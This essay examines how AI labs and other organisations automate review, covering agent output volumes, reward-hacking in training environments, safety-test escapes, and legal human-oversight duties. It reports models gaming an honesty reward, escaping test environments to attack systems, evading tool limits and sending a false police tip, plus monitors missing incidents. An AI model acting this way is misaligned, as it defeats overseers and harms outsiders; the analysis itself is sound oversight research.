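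Output inside the laboratories has grown much faster than the staff's reading time could. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (words or parts of words) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of this is presumably intermediate text that nobody needs to read, so the need for review has probably grown by much less. But even a small fraction of a fiftyfold increase could overwhelm a fixed number of reviewers.

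Laboratories have therefore begun to automate code review too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they merge into the shared code base. It doesn't report how often people also read these changes, how much time the software saves, or how many faults it misses.

Reading a few random patches is not enough to measure those misses. In an example from Jarmak, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one of them lowers a reviewer's measured catch rate from 100% to 50%. Jarmak suggests sampling 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items instead, then reweighting the results to match the real mix. The laboratory would first have to find 40 real defects, which requires the kind of careful review it is trying to cut back on.

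### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported how much of the company's research is now done by agents. The figures below come from The Rundown AI's summary of the report, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| What OpenAI counts | Figure for October 2026 | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided | 46%, up from 23% in March | Mistakes that someone found later |
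| Delegated tasks of four to eight human hours that succeeded | 35%, up from 13% in March | Mistakes that someone found later |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | $2,400 | The researcher's time spent checking the output |
| Average agent runtime per researcher per day | 5.7 eight-hour workdays | How much of the output needed checking |

The report also covers lines of code changed, experiments run and how researchers spend their time. The Rundown AI's summary gives no hours of review, and none of the report's headings covers errors found after a task had been counted as a success. An earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), gives no figure for review hours or for these errors. Interviewees did complain about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement, so the people doing the work could see some of the problems.

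In the September report, an AI classifier assessed whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. If it counted a subtle mistake as a success or excluded it as uncertain, the reported failure rate would be too low. Jarmak describes an experiment in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check showed that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

The September report does count one form of human involvement. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This count omits the time people spent reading work without intervening, which is most of what a reviewer does when the work is good.

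If a researcher did nothing all day except check 5.7 workdays of agent activity, each hour of activity would get about ten and a half minutes of checking. At the mid-August ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to one human workday, it would have got about 19 minutes. These figures overstate the shortage of checking time to the extent that agents spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Of the tasks in the published results, monitoring training runs is the closest to a check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of these tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The 79% doesn't measure the share of faults the agents caught, because if most training runs go smoothly, an agent that always reported no problem could score well while missing every fault.

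Saving on wages seems an unlikely reason for OpenAI to cut back on human review. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 24 hours of a reviewer's time, although OpenAI's own models presumably cost it less than the list price. Its researchers appear to value speed more. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A laboratory's visible saving may therefore be time, such as getting a result next week instead of next month, which a payroll report would not record.

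OpenAI has shown in mathematics that it can keep a record of errors found after release. In October it released results from an internal model and published a history of revisions to them. According to the history, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A similar history for AI-written research code would reveal far more about the quality of checking than a count of completed tasks.

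### Rating outputs and training tasks

Laboratories use ratings of a model's output both to train the model and to measure its progress. People working for outside contractors still do some of the rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates the scale, although a chat is not necessarily a rating. AI now does some of the rating too. OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether researchers' tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

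Much of a model's training takes place in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a scoring rule. If the rule is flawed, the model learns to earn points without doing the work. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after one model began addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

Anthropic had automated the review of these environments, but a person had to decide how to handle each one the software flagged. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could review them. It then froze changes for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

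Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the software's correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It does not report how many warnings reviewers wrongly dismissed or how much time automated review saves.

To learn what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. A poorly checked environment can thus cause harm much later, in behaviour that seems unrelated to it. This kind of delay creates a capability trap, but Anthropic accepted a visible loss of output to address the problem. Besides the freeze, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

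### Safety testing before release

Before releasing a model, laboratories test whether it could do dangerous things, such as breaking into computers. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three of these tests. An outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

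After OpenAI disclosed a cybersecurity incident, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents of its own. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three but overlooked another set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's routine monitoring had missed all four incidents.

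Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts and about 4,000 years to read them all. This volume is the strongest practical argument for automated monitors, since no laboratory could hire enough people to cover the same activity.

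Wide coverage doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. As a reviewer, Claude may also be prone to excuse behaviour that it engages in as an agent.

Both laboratories responded to the summer's incidents with stronger checks. Anthropic added a classifier to its testing environments that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also kept some high-risk training environments closed until someone could review them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

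OpenAI could measure how some of its restrictions affected its use of computing. When it moved work on its Astra model to more secure environments in August, the computing allocated to Astra experiments fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Researchers used most of the freed capacity for other models, so total use barely changed. OpenAI imposed the restriction even though it gives no comparable estimate of the harm prevented, so having precise figures for only one side of a decision doesn't always determine the outcome.

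### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed more errors. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or token, and evaded limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and notified each agency.

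In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This external cost was small, though it would have been larger if detectives had believed the tip. No missing payment or broken product would have alerted Anthropic to the mistake, so the company depended on its own monitoring to discover it. The police had no obvious way to tell that a tip submitted through their website came from a laboratory's model.

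Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In quality-cost terms, this is prevention rather than appraisal, because nobody has to review a form that the model can't send. The drawback is that an agent tested offline may behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic accepted this even though most of the direct harm had fallen on others, perhaps because incidents involving government agencies threaten its reputation and invite regulation.

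No public record shows that Anthropic dismissed a person who used to approve such actions, or that it left the step unchecked to save wages. The case is good evidence that an error affecting outsiders can go unnoticed for months, but not that cost accounting was the reason the check was missing.

### What the laboratories have yet to publish

There is no public comparison of human and automated checks on ordinary work inside a laboratory. To make one for code, a laboratory would have to assign patches at random to review by people or by software alone, since people would otherwise probably get the harder ones. It would then have to report, for each group, the hours of review per patch, the share of merged changes that staff later reversed or repaired, and the time it took to find each fault.

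Careful experts could examine a random sample of the agent actions that the classifier allowed. Their findings would include dangerous actions that nobody had noticed, which Anthropic's 52 cases leave out. A laboratory could also publish how often its errors affect outsiders and how long it takes to tell them.

None of these figures would explain why a laboratory automated a check. Canada's auditors could reconstruct the Phoenix decision because they obtained internal forecasts and warnings from before the launch. The laboratory equivalent would be a record of managers' decision to replace a reviewer, including any estimates of the time saved and the errors expected. It would show whether they had overlooked the errors or accepted them.

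## What happens when errors are counted or review is required by law

If managers cut too many checks because nobody records the errors, recording them should change which checks they keep. Some manufacturers have reported the cost of errors for decades, so there is some evidence of what happens. A legislature can also take the decision away from managers by requiring that a person stay involved.

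### Firms that report quality costs

A quality-cost report shows what a firm spends on prevention and checking alongside what failures cost it. Most firms don't produce one. *Cost of quality usage and its relationship to quality system maturity* (Sower, Quarles and Broussard, 2007) surveyed American organisations, and Quality Magazine reports that about a third of them systematically tracked these costs. Sower told the magazine he had seen no evidence that the share had risen substantially since. The most common reason for not tracking them was lack of management support, so the obstacle isn't mainly technical.

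Results differ in other surveys, which used different questions. *How much did quality assurance save your company last year?* describes a survey of 1,665 respondents, 60% of whom didn't know or didn't measure the financial effect of quality on their organisation. According to Medtech Insight's *Survey Finds 1/3 Of Device Firms Don't Measure The Cost Of Quality*, only 33% of medical device makers don't calculate the cost of quality. People who answer surveys about quality probably work for firms that take it seriously, so the share of all firms that keep such reports may be lower than these figures suggest.

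In *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs*, Ittner (1996) studied 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies that reported their quality costs. Most units kept reducing the cost of failures while spending the same or less on prevention and inspection. In *Long-run quality performance dynamics and quality cost changes*, Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann found a similar pattern in 204 reports from German, Austrian and Swiss plants between 1997 and 2013. Each report gave a plant's costs for the latest year and for three years earlier.

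| Quality cost | Average share of sales in the later year | Average change over three years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.5% | Almost none |
| Appraisal | 0.9% | −0.06 |
| Internal failure | 0.6% | −0.22 |
| External failure | 0.6% | −0.12 |
| Total | 2.6% | −0.40 |

Sales at these plants grew by an average of 46% over the three years, and the published regression implies that appraisal spending in euros rose by about 42%. A few fast-growing plants may have pulled both averages up, but the figures suggest that plants added checks more slowly than sales grew. They don't show that plants removed any checks, or that they made fewer mistakes after dismissing inspectors.

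Two smaller studies found the opposite. *The relationship between quality and quality cost for a manufacturing company* (2004) found that failure costs were lower when the company spent more on appraisal and prevention, and Chopra and Garg's *Behavior patterns of quality cost categories* (2011) reached the same conclusion from three years of data. The conflicting findings may describe different stages in the development of a quality system. Sower and colleagues found that total quality costs rise when an organisation with a very immature quality system starts to improve it, and that external failures make up a smaller share of the total as the system matures. A firm might first have to pay for checks and later need fewer of them per unit sold.

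None of these studies shows that reporting caused the improvement, because none compares similar firms with and without reports. The plants in Plewa and colleagues' data were also volunteers, recruited mainly through a professional magazine and promised feedback on how they compared with others. Sower and colleagues found no significant correlation between having a quality-cost system and growth in sales or profit. The studies suggest that firms don't necessarily keep checks once they count errors. A full set of figures can also show a manager that prevention has made some inspection unnecessary.

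The reports also have gaps. The questionnaire behind Plewa and colleagues' data defined external failure as warranty costs, returned goods and the related administration, which leaves out lost customers and what customers themselves lose. Youngdahl and Kellogg (1997) developed a way to classify customers' own losses, including the effort of making sure a service goes right, such as ringing an insurer to confirm that a form arrived. A firm would need a reason to collect such figures, since it doesn't bear those losses.

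### Two public bodies told to count

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, let 5,600 customer service staff go, and average waiting times on its telephone lines tripled. According to *Taxpayers must not bear brunt of new HMRC spending cuts* (2016), from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, callers spent about four million hours waiting in 2015–16, and each £1 that HMRC saved on telephone services cost them an estimated £4. The committee recommended that HMRC estimate its customers' costs and consider them when deciding how many staff it needed.

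HMRC had recruited 2,400 people before the committee made this recommendation, and waiting times recovered towards the end of 2015. Long queues and public criticism seem to have been enough to prompt the hiring, so the case is weak evidence that a figure for customers' time changes staffing. HMRC still planned to cut the cost of its personal tax services by about a third over five years. The committee asked it to measure how the quality of service affects how much tax it collects. That figure might influence the government more, because the government itself loses any tax that goes uncollected.

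Canada's procurement department has promised cost indicators for the replacement of its Phoenix payroll, but they can't have affected any decision yet, because planning continues until June 2027. Used alone, they could also encourage the wrong decision, because dismissing the people who correct pay errors would immediately lower the cost of processing each transaction. The Auditor General of Canada separately recommended better standards for timely and accurate pay, with results reported across the government. Managers would need to see those results alongside the cost indicators.

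Counting a backlog may do less to reduce it than setting a deadline, as Canada's late pay transactions show. Officials counted the backlog in every department the pay centre served, but between April and September 2025 it fell by 61% and 44% in the two departments due to move to the new system first, and by 21% in the others. The pay centre had given those two priority so that old errors would not carry over into the new system.

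### Measuring a check before removing it

An organisation can find out how useful a check is without waiting for complaints by auditing a random sample of unreviewed work, planting known errors, or removing the check in some units first.

An audit in a claims office would compare a random sample of claims that went straight to payment with a sample that reviewers had read. The number of claims that experts need to re-examine in each group is roughly

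n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the error rate with review and p₂ the rate without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the office an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the office needs 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 claims in each group. At an invented $20 a claim, auditing all 4,600 would cost $92,000, which is affordable for an office deciding whether to save $800,000 a year in wages.

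This assumes that the experts find every error. If they found only 70%, they would measure a rise from 0.7% to 1.4%, and the office would need about 3,300 claims in each group.

The method becomes impractical for rare errors, because the required sample grows about tenfold each time the error rates fall tenfold.

| Error rate with review | Error rate without review | Claims to audit in each group |
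|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

Suppose the office handles 100,000 claims a year and one claim in 10,000 contains an error costing $100,000, such as a refusal to pay for urgent surgery. If removing the reviewers doubled that rate, ten more of these errors would occur each year and cost $1 million, more than the reviewers' wages. The office would have to audit 470,000 claims, almost five years' worth, to detect the change. Even if an audit of 2,300 unreviewed claims found no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 130 a year. The office would do better to identify the kinds of claim where a severe error is possible and keep reviewing those.

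Testing reviewers with planted errors takes far fewer cases, because every planted case contains an error. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 60% and 78%. In the invented claims office, reviewers were worth their wages if they caught more than about 44% of errors, so this result would show that they were worth employing if real errors were as easy to spot as planted ones. The office would have to hide the planted errors among ordinary claims and, before they led to a payment, remove any that the reviewers missed. It would still need an audit to learn how many real errors arrive.

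Removing the check in some units first can reveal effects that the other two methods miss. Clerks may become more or less careful when they know nobody will read their work after them. The German bakery trial, for example, measured sales and staff turnover as well as mistakes.

The drawback is that offices differ for many other reasons. If a firm audits 230 claims in each of ten offices, and differences between offices account for 1% of the variation in errors, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (230 − 1) × 0.01, or 3.29. The 2,300 claims therefore provide only as much information as about 700 independent ones. A firm with two offices could hardly use the method.

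### Legal duties to keep a person involved

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The text, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

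For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and according to the law firm Cooley it took effect on 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards on how to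 comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Nobody will be able to measure for some time whether Article 14 helps reviewers catch more errors.

Some American states have set a narrower duty for health insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024, requires a licensed physician, or another licensed clinician competent in the issue, rather than software, to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The act is more specific than Article 14 because it specifies both the decision and the profession of the person who makes it. But an insurer could still give its clinicians more files than they can read and have a clinician's name on every denial.

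Regulators have no settled way to detect this. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would check whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. The checklist takes few resources but may pass an overseer who catches no errors. The test measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs specialists, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may need repeating whenever the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using the test when a checklist gives an unclear result, and warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

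### Whether required reviewers can review

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise the decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Most of the research he reviews finds that people oversee algorithms badly. They accept wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. American judges, for example, regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly when they did so.

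If people can't correct an algorithm's mistakes, a rule that requires them to try makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. Green's example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing because they could use their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that the program is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

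Rules that require human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the chief of police all blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose to use the system more responsible than the officers who followed it.

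Green's evidence is mostly about older prediction tools, and it is mixed. Staff who screened child-welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to start using it only after public review and approval. The MASAI researchers did something similar when they tested AI-supported screening before recommending that anyone rely on it.

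*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't in practice judge independently, which is close to nominal review. It proposes testing a reviewer's power instead of recording that a review took place. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is, but its tests are specific enough to apply to the claims office.

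| What the reviewer needs | A test in the claims office |
|---|---|
| Time | Average minutes per claim, against a minimum |
| Evidence | Whether reviewers see the original documents or only the software's summary |
| Skill and attention | Share of planted errors that they catch |
| Authority | Share of their objections that change the decision |

The last column adapts the proposals to claims. Review time is the easiest to measure but the least informative, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a claim and still miss the error. The rate at which reviewers override the software is also ambiguous, as Kasneci and Kasneci note, because a very good system needs few corrections. Yet according to Green, European and British data protection guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. A reviewer who has to disagree sometimes to satisfy a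 regulator may start overruling correct decisions. Planted errors avoid this problem because the office knows which decisions the reviewer should have changed.

Defenders of mandates can reply that even a weak one makes somebody responsible. Agent Liability EU, a website about the AI Act, describes Article 26(2) as a staffing obligation under which organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with competence and authority. Customers then have someone to complain to, and regulators can ask what that person knew. A mandate also keeps experienced staff in place, whereas Canada's government let pay advisors go and then had trouble replacing them.

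The reply works only if the people who control the conditions of the review are held responsible. A reviewer with two minutes per claim can't refuse the workload, and holding her responsible protects the manager who set it. Green argues that this would be unfair even if human oversight were reliable, because agency leaders and suppliers would still escape responsibility for choosing the system. Kasneci and Kasneci's proposal to name someone responsible for the safety of the whole system meets part of this objection, if that person is senior enough to add staff or switch the software off.

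### Which remedy fits which problem

Counting errors, making firms liable for them and requiring review address different problems.

| Remedy | Costs hidden from the firm | Costs that outsiders bear | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Corrects the figures | Reveals the cost but doesn't make the firm pay | Exposes it if the firm measures catch rates |
| Liability | Gives the firm a reason to look | Makes the firm pay when victims notice and claim | Makes missed errors more expensive |
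| Mandate | Keeps the check whatever the figures say | Protects outsiders if the check works | Can cause it |

In the invented claims office, an accurate count would save the ten reviewers' jobs only in the version with higher hidden costs. In the original version, dismissing them would save $800,000 a year in wages and lose $560,000 to errors (1,400 errors at $400 each), so the firm would still gain $240,000 a year.

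If the firm were liable for the $500 that each error costs a customer, its own cost per error in the original version would rise to $900, and it would keep the reviewers. But customers have to notice the mistake and claim. If only a quarter did, the firm would expect to pay $525 per error, or $735,000 in total, and would still save $65,000 by dismissing the team. It would keep the reviewers only if more than about a third of the affected customers claimed. Many people whom an insurer slightly underpays never find out, so liability works best for errors that someone outside the firm can discover, such as a faulty brake.

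A mandate applies whether or not customers notice. Suppose the law required a person to approve every claim, and the office kept two of its ten reviewers to do so. At 1,600 working hours a year each, they would have less than two minutes per claim, compared with almost ten for the full team. If they caught 100 errors, they would prevent $90,000 of harm and cost $160,000, so the firm and its customers together would be worse off than with no review. The firm would still prefer this to keeping all ten, because it would be $120,000 better off.

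A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum catch rate on planted errors instead of a signature. The regulator would also have to decide whether software may meet the standard. A law requiring a person to review every claim would stop the office from relying on the automated check alone, even though that was its best choice.
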